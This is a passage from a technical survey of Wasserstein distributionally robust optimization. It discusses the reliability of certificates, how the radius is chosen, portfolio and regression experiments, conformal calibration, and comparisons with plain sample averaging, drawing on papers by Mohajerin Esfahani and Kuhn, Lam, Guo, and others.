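where ε_N is of order 1/√N. Suppose that ε_N is 0.02 and we want protection against any test distribution within 0.2 of P. Solving for ε gives a radius of 0.21, so the sampling error adds only about half of ε_N. With the containment argument, we would have to add the distance between P and P_N to 0.2. For a thousand samples from the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube that distance is at least 0.23, so the radius would be at least 0.43. Azizian and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound, so at a fixed radius the certificate converges to the robust cost around P.

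The training data contain no information about how far the test distribution will be from P, so the user has to supply the distance. The kind of change the user expects also matters, because it determines whether the distance depends on the order. If instrument drift shifts every measurement by 0.2, the test distribution is 0.2 away at every order. If 5% of the population is replaced by people whose measurements lie 4 units away, the distance is 0.2 at order 1 but 0.89 at order 2.

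A ball that allows reweighting can assign a smaller penalty to the second kind of change. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study balls that allow first reweighting the samples, with a penalty set by a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler, and then moving them, with a transport cost. Changing an even split between two classes to 55–45 incurs a Kullback-Leibler penalty of only 0.005. They also allow transport costs that are zero for small moves and rise gradually for larger ones. Earlier experiments found that both features make adversarial training more effective.

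For transport alone, Birrell and Shen compare the optimal robust loss around the training data with the one around P. They prove that the first exceeds the second by more than 2D_N + t with probability at most exp(−2Nt²/M²), and that the same limit applies to the probability of it falling short by more than that amount. Here M is the highest possible loss and D_N measures the complexity of the class. With M = 1 and 10,000 samples, t is about 0.012 for 95% reliability in each direction. The radius doesn't appear in the bound, so a small radius doesn't weaken it.

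The result for the combined balls only covers classification, and its failure probability has an extra term for each class. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the population, its term alone stays above 0.05 until N reaches about 15,000. Birrell and Shen regard convergence to the robust problem around P as more meaningful for adversarial training than a one-sided bound. That is reasonable if the worst case around P is the real target. A certificate for the expected loss would require adding 2D_N + t to the robust cost, which brings back an error term.

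### The cost of the decision after a shift

Even a valid certificate for the test distribution doesn't show that the robust decision is a good one there. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess cost, which is the expected cost of the decision under the test distribution minus the lowest cost that any decision could achieve there. They use the order-1 distance and assume bounded data and losses whose Lipschitz constant is at most L. If the test distribution is at distance s from P, their bound for the robust decision is the sum of

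- L · max(s − ε, 0), for the part of the shift that the ball does not cover,
- the penalty, which is how much the robust cost of x⋆ around P exceeds J⋆,
- J⋆ minus the lowest achievable cost under the test distribution, and
- a sampling error of order 1/√N.

For sample averaging, the first term is L · s and there is no penalty. A larger radius covers more of the shift but increases the penalty, whereas it only worsened the earlier bounds.

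The gain may be smaller than it looks. The penalty is at most ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss at x⋆. If that constant equals L, the penalty can cancel the first term's entire saving. The bound for the robust decision is clearly better only when the loss at x⋆ is less steep than the steepest loss in the class.

An example in the paper shows this cancellation. The cost is |1 − xξ| with x between 0 and 1, and ξ is always 1 under P. Sample averaging gives x = 1. The robust cost of x is 1 − x + εx, so the robust decision is also x = 1 for every radius ε below 1. If ξ is always 1.5 in the test data, both methods have a cost of 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the ball covers the shift, but the penalty is also 0.5, and the two bounds are equal as well.

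Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, a method in which the user sets an acceptable expected cost on the training data. It then selects the decision whose expected cost rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. If the acceptable cost in the example is 0.3, robust satisficing chooses x = 0.7. The cost is then only 0.05 at ξ = 1.5, but if ξ falls to 0.5 instead, the cost is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for x = 1.

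Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows its size but not its direction, they can set the radius equal to that size, and the Wasserstein ball then has the better bound, up to sampling error. If the user knows the direction but has guessed the size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far enough below the true size. It is enough for the guess to be at most 1 − k/L times the true size, where k is the rate at which the expected cost of robust satisficing can rise with distance. When the guess is correct or too high, the bounds do not settle which method is better.

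## How is the radius chosen in practice, and does the guarantee survive the choice?

At the sample sizes most users have, the theorems rarely give a radius small enough to be useful, so users use their data to choose the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn test three ways of doing this on a simulated portfolio problem. With hold-out selection and cross-validation they aim for the best out-of-sample performance, and with the bootstrap for a target reliability.

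### Selection procedures

In hold-out selection, the user sets aside part of the data, say 20%, as a validation set. They solve the robust problem on the other 80% for every radius on a list, compute the loss of each decision on the validation set, and keep the radius with the lowest loss. The final decision and its certificate come from the 80%, and the validation samples are used only to choose the radius.

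In k-fold cross-validation, the user divides the data into k parts, often five, and runs the hold-out method k times, each time with a different part as the validation set. The user then averages the k selected radii and solves the robust problem with this average radius and all N samples. This takes about k times as long as the hold-out method.

The bootstrap looks for the smallest radius that gives a reliability of 1 − β:

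1. Draw N samples with replacement from the training data, and repeat this 50 times. Each resample misses about a third of the original samples, which become its validation set.
2. On each resample, solve the robust problem for every radius on the list. Record the certificate, and estimate the decision's cost on the validation set.
3. Find the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the estimated cost in at least a fraction 1 − β of the resamples.
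4. Solve the robust problem with this radius on the original N samples.

### The portfolio experiment

The simulated market has ten assets. The yearly return of asset i is the sum of a common factor, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2%, and an independent asset-specific term, normal with mean 3i% and standard deviation 2.5i%. Average returns therefore rise from 3% for asset 1 to 30% for asset 10, whose specific term has ten times the standard deviation. The investor cannot sell short, and minimises the average loss plus ten times the average loss over the worst 20% of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance has order 1, and the distance between two sets of returns is the sum of the absolute differences across the ten assets.

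With this distance and no limits on the returns, the slope-penalty formula is exact, and the robust cost of a portfolio x is

cost on the training data + 51ε · (largest share in x)

The factor is 51 because an extra unit of loss in the worst fifth counts once in the average and 10/0.2 = 50 times in the risk term. The penalty is 51ε for a portfolio invested entirely in one asset and 5.1ε for one split equally across the assets. The robust portfolio therefore approaches an equal split as the radius grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this and also observe it.

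They used training sets of 30, 300 and 3,000 samples, with 200 independent training sets of each size. The returns are yearly, so even 30 samples would take thirty years to collect. Since the returns are normal, they could calculate the true cost of every portfolio from a formula. At all three sizes, the out-of-sample cost first fell as the radius grew and then rose. A small penalty keeps the investor from investing heavily in assets that happened to do well in the sample, while a large one also keeps the investor from acting on real differences between the assets.

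Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose steeply towards 1 near the radius with the lowest cost. Increasing the radius therefore improved the portfolio while the certificate was noticeably unreliable, and began to harm it once the certificate was almost always valid. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically. It doesn't hold in general, because a newsvendor facing unrestricted demand orders the same amount at every radius, so the cost stays flat while the reliability rises.

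Finding the best radius requires knowing the true distribution, so selection procedures can only approximate it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested 28 candidate radii between 0 and 0.9. With hold-out selection, the robust portfolios tended to have lower out-of-sample costs than both the sample-average portfolios and those from a robust method by Bertsimas and colleagues, which builds its ambiguity set from a goodness-of-fit test. The sample-average certificate was too optimistic, especially at small N, while the robust certificates were conservative. Compared with hold-out selection, five-fold cross-validation lowered the cost slightly and raised the reliability considerably. As a benchmark, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also picked the best radius using 200,000 extra samples. They warn that choosing the radius for the lowest cost may sacrifice reliability, even with this ideal choice.

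The selected radii all shrank at about 1/√N, much faster than the containment rate N^(−1/10). A radius that shrank faster than 1/√N would probably not work, because even if only one portfolio were allowed, its training cost would differ from its true cost by order 1/√N, and the penalty has to cover that difference. Like the quantile regression experiment, this one kept the dimension fixed.

In a second experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn bounded the probability that the chosen portfolio beats the three riskiest assets at once. They chose the radius with a variant of cross-validation, taking the smallest one at which the robust upper bound reaches the event's frequency in the held-out data. Over 300 training sets, these radii shrank faster than in the portfolio problem. They conjecture that this is because there is no decision to optimise, so there is no optimiser's curse to offset.

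The worst-case probability of an event offers another explanation. In the worst case, the samples nearest the event move into it first. Let f be the density of the samples' distances from the event, evaluated at its boundary. Moving all samples within a distance d into the event raises its probability by about fd and requires a radius of about fd²/2. A radius ε therefore raises the probability by about √(2fε), so a radius of order 1/N is enough to offset a sampling error of order 1/√N.

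### Adding a constant to the sample-average certificate

Sample averaging has no radius to tune, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add a constant Δ to its certificate, J_SAA. They use the same bootstrap to choose the smallest Δ that reaches the target reliability. Adding Δ does not change the portfolio.

The reliability of the sample-average certificate closely matched targets of 90% and 75%. The robust certificates were more cautious than requested, with reliability noticeably above the target. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that the radius comes out too large because the resamples overlap and so are not independent. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since Δ was chosen using the same kind of resamples and the sample-average certificate still met its target.

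A sample-average portfolio with a bootstrapped constant had a certificate as reliable as the user asked for, so the case for the robust portfolio has to rest on its lower cost, not on reliability alone. Neither portfolio's certificate is proven to reach its target reliability at N = 30. For the newsvendor with unrestricted demand, the Wasserstein ball only adds a constant.

### Why a tuned radius falls outside the theorems

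The containment theorem guarantees the certificate for any radius of at least ε_N(β), even one chosen after seeing the data, because if the ball of radius ε_N(β) contains the true distribution, so does every larger ball. But a tuned radius is usually far below ε_N(β), so the theorem doesn't cover it. The faster-rate theorems have their own thresholds, with constants that are also too large for typical tuned radii to meet them.

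Tuning for performance also does not target the certificate's validity, which depends on the radius even when the decision stays the same. The validation cost depends only on the decision. For the ten equally good assets from the start of the report, with distance measured by the largest change in any return, the robust portfolio is the same at every radius, so all radii have the same validation cost. A user who breaks ties in favour of the smallest radius therefore chooses ε = 0, which gives a reliability of about 0.1%.

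Such ties occur in practice too. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) compared seven candidate radii for a newsvendor problem in 100 validation settings, and all seven gave the same order quantity in every setting.

When the decisions differ, the lowest validation cost is subject to the optimiser's curse, but the bias is mild if the list of candidates is short and the validation set is large.

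### What "certified" means in a portfolio of 476 assets

Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, maximise the worst-case expected logarithmic growth of an investor's wealth. They replace the logarithm with the lowest of several tangent lines, which turns the robust problem into a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of assets. This approximation is never below the logarithm, and with enough tangent lines it is above it by at most a chosen tolerance. They prove that the resulting portfolio's worst-case growth is within this tolerance of the best possible.

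Their certificate therefore covers the error from simplifying the optimisation problem. They set the tolerance to 0.001. Because the returns are daily, this tolerance corresponds to 0.25 in logarithmic growth per year. That is not small, but the largest error they measured was 0.00023 a day. For 1,000 assets, the linear program took a median of 0.13 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for an exact method.

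Hsieh and Gan's bound on growth on new data still requires the ball to contain the true distribution. In their largest experiment, they chose a portfolio of 475 stocks and a riskless asset each month from 2021 to 2025, using the previous month's daily returns, which gave about 21 samples in 476 dimensions. If the stocks moved independently with a daily standard deviation of only 1%, a new day would lie about 5 away from the nearest recorded day in the distance they use, which sums the absolute differences in returns across all assets. Their largest radius was 1, so none of their balls would contain the true distribution.

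They tried five radii and measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|
| Sample averaging | 0.95 | 518% |
| Radius 0.0001 | 0.93 | 477% |
| Radius 0.001 | 0.76 | 281% |
| Radius 0.01 | 1.11 | 364% |
| Radius 0.1 | 0.71 | 110% |
| Radius 1 | 0.63 | 81% |
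| Equal shares, held throughout | 0.63 | 83% |

The radius 0.01 has the best Sharpe ratio, but an investor could not have known this in 2021. The ratio falls, rises and falls again along the list, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. The stocks were selected because they had complete prices for the whole period, so companies that disappeared during it are missing. Hsieh and Gan present the list of radii as a sensitivity analysis, not as a way to choose one.

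They also ran a simulation with ten assets, 500 repetitions, and training sets of 10, 100 and 500 samples. As the radius grew, reliability increased, while out-of-sample growth first improved and then worsened. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had found the same pattern with a different objective.

### A bound from held-out samples

The simplest way to restore a valid bound is to set aside n samples that play no part in fitting the decision or choosing the radius. Once the decision is fixed, its losses on these test samples are independent draws whose mean is the out-of-sample cost. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

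Prob{ out-of-sample cost ≥ test average + t } ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(log 20/(2n)), or about 1.22/√n. The test average plus this margin is a certificate with 95% reliability. The margin is 0.27 with 20 test samples and 0.039 with 1,000. It does not depend on the dimension of the data, the number of parameters or the method that produced the decision, but it grows in proportion to the width of the range of the losses.

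The same samples can also be used to choose the radius, but the margin is then somewhat larger. With K candidate radii, the union bound replaces log 20 with log(20K). For the 28 radii in the portfolio experiment, the margin with 1,000 samples rises from 0.039 to 0.056. The bound applies only to the decision fitted on the training part. Cross-validation ends by solving the problem again on all the data, and the bound does not cover this new decision.

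One may object that a test set makes the theory of Wasserstein balls unnecessary. It can certify any decision, including one from sample averaging, with an explicit margin and no assumption about the distribution except that losses are bounded.

The usual objection to a test set is that it uses up scarce data. If a fifth of the samples are held out, the margin is 0.50 for N = 30, 0.16 for N = 300 and 0.05 for N = 3,000. With 30 samples the bound is nearly useless, and only 24 are left to fit the decision. A robust certificate uses all N samples both to fit the decision and to bound its expected loss.

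That reply would be stronger if the theorems gave usable radii at N = 30. With a thousand samples in the ten-dimensional cube and a loss with slope at most 1, the explicit containment radius adds up to 0.95 to the certificate, while holding out 200 of the samples as a test set adds 0.087. For bounded losses and at least a few hundred samples, the test set clearly gives the better certificate. It helps less when losses are unbounded, as with normal returns, because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. It also certifies the decision only for the distribution that produced the test samples, whereas a Wasserstein ball can also cover some distribution shift.

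### Learning the centre and the radius from other problems

Another way to save data is to calibrate the radius on other problems of the same kind. Guo centres the ball on a distribution from a predictive model instead of on the training samples, and trains a second model to predict how far this centre lies from the true distribution. The prediction may be too low, so Guo corrects it with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin with guaranteed coverage.

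The correction requires T calibration problems for which the true distance is known. For each one, Guo subtracts the predicted distance from the true one. The radius for a new problem is its predicted distance plus the k-th smallest of these T errors, where k is (T + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1. The ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, so the robust certificate is valid with at least that probability.

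This probability is an average over problems, so it can be much lower for some kinds of problem. The true distances are also normally available only in simulations, where the researcher knows the distribution.

Guo tested the method at a 95% target on two types of simulated problem. The newsvendor test had 25,000 problems, with five families of demand distributions and between 20 and 500 samples. The portfolio test had 4,000 problems with five assets and 25 samples each. The table shows how often the ball contained the true distribution, and the ball's average radius.

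| Centre and radius | Newsvendor: containment | Newsvendor: radius | Portfolio: containment | Portfolio: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples, bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Learned centre, predicted radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 9.96 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 100% | 1.119 |

The conformal correction worked as intended on average, but the newsvendor's containment ranged from 84% to 98% across individual combinations of demand family and sample size. The decisions did not improve. The newsvendor's average cost above the optimum rose from 0.68 with the training samples at the centre to 1.22 with the learned centre, whatever the radius. Because demand was unrestricted, the radius could not affect the order, so the whole difference comes from the centre.

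In the portfolio test, the average excess cost was 0.0033 for all four methods. All four certificates were also valid in every problem, even though the bootstrap balls never contained the true distribution. This is direct evidence that a certificate can be valid without containment. Guo could only approximate the distances in this test, and in a check on ten cases the approximation was off by 25% on average. An error of that size could change the 95.3% figure, but the bootstrap balls would still miss the true distribution, because their radius was less than a quarter of that of the balls that contained it most of the time.

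The method is fragile when the new problems differ from the calibration problems. In a test where the predictive model depended on side information and had the wrong form, the conformal balls contained the true distribution in 19% of 1,000 problems, compared with 69% for conformal balls around the training samples. Guo also applied the method to real portfolios of 49 US industries and of ten exchange-traded funds. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration problems, but there were only 12. The radius was therefore infinite, because the rule required the 13th smallest error and there were only 12 errors.

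### Conformal prediction as a guide to the radius

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the simpler task of finding a threshold that a new score will stay below with 90% probability. The threshold is an estimated quantile, so the guarantee is about a probability, not an expected cost. The 90% quantile of the N calibration scores is too low about half the time. Conformal prediction corrects this by using a higher-ranked score. The robust method adds the radius to the quantile, because Long and colleagues use the infinite-order Wasserstein distance, which lets no score move further than the radius.

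The gap between the conformal threshold and the plain quantile is therefore a radius in disguise. In large samples it is about

√(log(1/β)/(2N)) / f

where f is the density of the scores at the true quantile. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the numerator is 0.039, the same as the Hoeffding margin above. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, f is 1 and the radius is also about 0.039. For standard normal scores, f is only 0.175 at the 90% quantile, and the formula gives 0.22. The right radius thus depends on how densely the scores lie where it matters, and no single conversion works for all distributions.

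Long and colleagues recommend this number as a reference or starting point, and stress that it is not a certified radius. It makes one quantile safe but does not ensure that the ball contains the true distribution. A user who adopts it gets the conformal threshold and its guarantee, so the ball adds nothing for this quantile. Long and colleagues also say that a radius chosen by validation or judgement carries no high-probability guarantee for the true distribution.

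A smaller radius can still do well. In 500 simulated runs with 1,000 normal scores, the robust threshold with a radius of 4/√N reached the target reliability and averaged 1.40, closer to the true quantile of 1.28 than the Hoeffding-based conformal threshold, which averaged 1.55. But Long and colleagues picked the constant 4 because it worked in the simulation. They used 6 for exponential scores, and uniform scores needed only 1, so a user who doesn't know the distribution could easily choose too small a constant.

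They also tested both methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The score of a label is 1 minus the probability that an image classifier assigns to it, and the prediction for an image is the set of all labels with scores below the threshold. Each of 1,000 random splits used 1,000 images for calibration and 49,000 for evaluation. They aimed for the sets to contain the true label for at least 90% of images in at least 90% of the splits.

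With a radius of 0.02, 90.6% of the splits met this standard, and the sets had 2.3 labels on average. A radius of 0.03 raised the share to 96.5%, but in 6% of the splits the threshold exceeded 1 and the sets included all 1,000 labels. A conformal threshold based on exact binomial probabilities met the standard in 90.4% of the splits with an average of 2.0 labels, and it had no radius to tune.

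## Does the robust decision do better than plain sample averaging?

The robust decision can have a higher expected loss than the sample-average one even when its certificate is valid. In the regression with a single predictor and a true slope of 1, an order-2 radius of 1.39/√N gives a certificate that holds with probability 97.5% in large samples, but it also puts the robust slope about 1.39/√N below the least-squares slope. Under squared-error loss, the expected loss above the optimum is the squared error of the slope, which averages 1/N for least squares and (1 + 1.39²)/N, or about 2.9/N, for the robust method. However, the training error of least squares is a valid bound only about half the time.

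With 100 samples, the expected cost is 1.01 for sample averaging and 1.03 for the robust decision. Someone who needs a dependable bound may accept this small difference, but a valid certificate is no reason to expect the robust decision to have a lower expected cost.

### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that something similar holds for smooth problems in general. Let the excess cost of a decision be its true expected cost minus J⋆. The theorem requires that

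- the expected cost is twice differentiable and x⋆ satisfies the usual second-order conditions for a minimum,
- the dimension of the decision stays fixed as N grows, and the radius ε tends to zero,
- the error of the robust decision is approximately Y/√N + εK, where Y is a normal vector with mean zero and K is a fixed vector, and
- moving away from x⋆ in the direction K raises the expected cost at second order.

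The excess cost of sample averaging is then at least as good as that of the robust decision, in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance. This means that, in the large-sample limit, the expected value of f(N · excess cost) is no larger for sample averaging, for every non-decreasing convex function f. So anyone who wants a low cost and dislikes uncertainty about it will prefer sample averaging or be indifferent.

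The argument is short. Near x⋆ the excess cost is half a quadratic form in the error, with the matrix C of second derivatives. Substituting the error of the robust decision gives

excess cost ≈ YᵀCY/(2N) + ε²KᵀCK/2 + εKᵀCY/√N

The first term is the excess cost of sample averaging. The second is positive, and the third can have either sign. Because Y and −Y are equally likely and give the same first term, the third term averages zero whatever the value of the first. Robustness therefore adds a fixed amount and some noise to the excess cost. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√N, both additions become negligible relative to the first term, and if it shrinks more slowly, the fixed amount dominates.

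In the slope example with ε = c/√N, N times the robust slope's excess cost is (Z − c)², where Z is standard normal. The robust slope is better than the least-squares slope when Z exceeds c/2, which means the least-squares slope happened to be too high. This occurs in 24% of training sets for c = 1.39 and 48% for c = 0.1. For c = 0.1, the robust slope's average excess cost is 1% higher than that of least squares.

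Lam applies the theorem to divergence balls, to explicit penalties, and to order-1 Wasserstein balls when the cost is convex in ξ, which makes the slope-penalty formula exact. The argument also applies at order 2, where the shift that Blanchet and colleagues derived has the same form. If K is zero, as for the newsvendor whose order does not depend on the radius, the robust and sample-average decisions do not differ at this level of accuracy.

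With the right penalty, ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the coefficients, always has a lower expected error than least squares. This classical result seems to contradict the theorem, but Lam points out that the gain is only of order 1/N², while the excess loss is of order 1/N. For a slope of 1 and 100 samples, the best ridge penalty lowers the expected excess loss from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Lam adds that the penalty introduces noise of order N^(−3/2), which is larger than the gain. The lower average still helps someone who solves many such problems, but in this example the gain is a ten-thousandth of the total loss.

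### When N is not large

What counts as a large sample depends on the problem. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 instead of 1. Robust regression moves the least-squares slope towards zero by about ε, but not past it. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.1, as large as the slope, and a radius ε of about 0.07 lowers the expected excess cost by 30%. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.03, and no radius lowers the expected excess cost by more than 0.01%.

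The gain is hard to achieve because the user doesn't know the slope. If the slope were 1, the same radius of 0.07 would raise the expected excess cost by about half. This is one reason to choose the radius by validation, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn did in the portfolio experiment where robust portfolios tended to have the lower cost.

Lam lists small samples, high dimension and nonsmooth costs among the exceptions to his theorem. For nonsmooth costs, the excess cost of sample averaging can shrink like 1/√N instead of 1/N, and in some examples a divergence ball restores the faster rate.

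### As many coefficients as samples

The case for robustness is much stronger when the number of parameters is comparable to N. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) study linear regression with d coefficients when d and N grow together and d/N approaches a fixed ratio ρ. The features are independent and normal with variance 1/d, and the Wasserstein ball allows perturbations of the features but not the responses. With a radius of order 1/√N, the average squared error per coefficient converges to a fixed positive number. They compute this limit using a theorem on Gaussian matrices that replaces the random data matrix with two random vectors. This reduces the calculation to a minimax problem in at most four scalar variables, which a computer can solve quickly for each radius.

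In the experiments, a tenth of the coefficients are non-zero, the mean squared coefficient is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The theoretical curves reach their minimum at roughly the same radius as simulations with only 500 coefficients, and features with Bernoulli or Poisson distributions give similar curves.

For squared error at order 2 with Euclidean distance, the best achievable error can also be calculated by hand, because every robust solution is a ridge solution for some penalty. Write v for the noise variance. If d is below N, least squares has an error of vρ/(1 − ρ) per coefficient. The lowest error e over all radii solves

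ρe² + (1 − ρ + ρv)e = ρv

The table uses v = 0.1. For ρ = 1.2, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the least-squares column refers to the shortest of them.

| Coefficients per sample | Least squares | Robust, best radius | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0111 | 0.0110 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.186 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 0.667 | 0.351 | 47% |

With the right radius, the robust decision halves the error of plain sample averaging when there are 1.25 samples per coefficient. The improvement almost disappears at ten samples per coefficient, as Lam's theorem would suggest.

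The out-of-sample cost in this model is v plus the error per coefficient. At ρ = 0.8, least squares has a training cost of 0.02 and an out-of-sample cost of 0.50, a severe case of the optimiser's curse. At the best radius, about 0.43/√N, the out-of-sample cost and the certificate are both 0.286. The two match for every ρ in the limit, because the certificate at the best radius is then v/(1 − ρ + ρe), and the equation for e makes this equal to v + e.

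In the limit, the reliability (the probability that the certificate holds) jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the radius with the lowest true expected loss. A smaller radius lowers the certificate and raises the true loss, so the certificate fails. A slightly larger radius raises the certificate but barely changes the true loss, so the certificate holds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw an approximate version of this pattern in their portfolio simulations but had no theoretical explanation. The regression calculation shows that the pattern can be exact, but it is unclear whether it explains the portfolio results.

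The best radius depends on the noise variance and the size of the coefficients, and Aolaritei and colleagues' formulas require both as inputs. They offer their method as a substitute for cross-validation that takes little computation, but a user would first have to estimate both quantities.

If only a few coefficients matter, a different norm helps more. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat squared error for every order p from 2 to infinity. They show that the robust cost is

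max over t of (1/N) Σ (|residual_i| + t_i‖β‖_*)²

where t_i ≥ 0 is the distance that sample i moves, and the average of t_i^p is at most ε^p. Order 2 gives the square-root LASSO again. At infinite order every sample can move by the full ε, which amounts to adversarial training on the worst small perturbation of each input.

Stefansson and colleagues bound the average squared error of the predictions at the training inputs for the whole family. The bound is of order 1/√N in general, and 1/N if few coefficients are non-zero and the features are not too strongly correlated. The required radius doesn't depend on the noise level, an advantage that earlier work had established only for the two ends of the range.

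Their general bound can be compared with least squares in an extreme case with 10,000 samples and 10,000 features. Suppose the features are ±1, the noise has variance 1, and the only non-zero coefficient equals 1. Least squares fits the training responses exactly, noise included, so its error is 1. With a radius of 0.089 at order 2, the robust method's error is at most about 0.55 with a probability above 90%, according to the bound. With only 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, the bound is about 1.6, which is too high to show an improvement over least squares. The robust method's actual error may be far lower than the bound in both cases. When there are more features than samples, a radius that is too small helps little, because the method then returns the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

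### Trading expected cost for variance

So far the comparison has been between expected costs. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that this misses the main benefit of robustness, which is a lower variance of the cost on new data. Their results concern smooth divergences, such as Kullback-Leibler, and not Wasserstein balls. Nature can reweight the samples and pays a penalty of 1/δ times the divergence, so a larger δ means more robustness. For small δ, the robust objective is approximately

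average cost + δ/(2φ″(1)) · variance of the cost

where φ is the function that defines the divergence, and φ″(1) = 1 for Kullback-Leibler.

The solution therefore moves away from x⋆ by order δ, in a direction that lowers the variance. The expected cost has zero gradient at x⋆, so the move raises it only by order δ². The variance generally has a nonzero gradient there, so it falls by order δ. The expected cost also changes by a term of order δ/N that can have either sign, so a little robustness sometimes lowers the expected cost too.

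Gotoh and colleagues estimated both effects by resampling. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. In a portfolio of ten industries, fitted to 50 months of returns, every positive δ lowered the expected utility, but δ = 3 lowered it by only 0.07% and reduced the variance by 42%. They judged values of δ between 2 and 5 reasonable for the portfolio. Sets built to contain the true distribution with 90% to 99% confidence correspond to values of δ between 55 and 63, which gave very conservative portfolios.

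Lam objects that any risk aversion should already be in the cost function. The portfolio example seems open to this objection, because its objective is a utility function that already penalises risky returns. Gotoh and colleagues would reply that the variance also matters because, when the cost varies widely across outcomes, a small error in the outcomes' probabilities can greatly change the expected cost. This is a good argument if the test distribution may differ from the training distribution, but a weaker one if they are the same.

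Using a Wasserstein ball does not necessarily lower the variance of the loss. In the regression with slope 1 and normal data, the fixed radius of 0.1 that shrinks the slope to 0.9 also raises the variance of the loss from 2 to 2.04. At first order, it reduces the loss's sensitivity to changes in the data, measured by the root-mean-square gradient, which drops from 2 to about 1.81. This is useful if new inputs are less accurate than the old ones. If only the new inputs have a measurement error, with variance 0.25, the expected loss is 1.25 for a slope of 1 and 1.21 for a slope of 0.9.

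### Does another ambiguity set give a tighter certificate?

If the certificate matters most, one can ask which ambiguity set gives the lowest one. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn pose this as an optimisation problem over all ways of turning data into a certificate and a decision. They require the probability of disappointment, meaning that the true cost exceeds the certificate, to fall at least as fast as exp(−rN) for a chosen rate r. A single method is the least conservative of those that meet this requirement, and it takes the worst case over a ball in relative entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence).

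This follows from large deviations theory. If the true distribution is Q, the probability that N samples look like P_N is roughly exp(−N · KL(P_N‖Q)). The certificate must therefore account for the expected cost under Q when KL(P_N‖Q) is below r, but not when it is above r, because the data would then be sufficiently rare under Q. Taking the worst case over exactly the distributions with KL(P_N‖Q) ≤ r is thus both sufficient and necessary.

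A divergence ball is also easier to calibrate than a Wasserstein ball. In the regression with one predictor, the Wasserstein radius for 95% reliability had to be ten times larger for a slope of 0.1 than for a slope of 1. A divergence ball of radius r contains only reweightings of the samples, and its robust cost exceeds the training average by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the cost. The sampling error is proportional to the same standard deviation, so r = 1.35/N gives 95% reliability in large samples whatever the slope.

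However, this optimality applies only to the certificate, not to the true cost of the decision, to which Lam's theorem still applies in smooth problems. With a fixed r, the certificate also stays above J⋆ by a margin that does not vanish as more data arrives. The optimal ball contains distributions that put a probability of about r on any possible outcome, however remote, so its certificate is infinite when the cost is unbounded. A Wasserstein certificate stays finite as long as the order of the distance matches the growth of the cost.

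Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the set through the decision problem itself. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between two distributions' expectations over some class of functions. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is an example, with all functions of slope at most 1. Fang and colleagues use only the costs of the allowed decisions. Their set contains every distribution Q with

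E_Q[h(x, ξ)] ≤ (1/N) Σ h(x, ξ_i) + ε for every x in X

and a bounded second moment, where ε is in units of cost. For the set to contain P, ε must cover the largest sampling error among the decisions, and this is of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors. The excess cost of the robust decision shrinks at the same rate. Fang and colleagues call these rates dimension-free, and explain that this refers only to the exponent, since the constants may still depend on the problem's structure. The approach needs only a bound on the sampling error of each decision's average cost, so it extends to heavy-tailed costs, dependent samples and data with outliers. To make the problem computable, they enforce the condition at randomly drawn decisions only. This enlarges the set, so the certificate remains valid.

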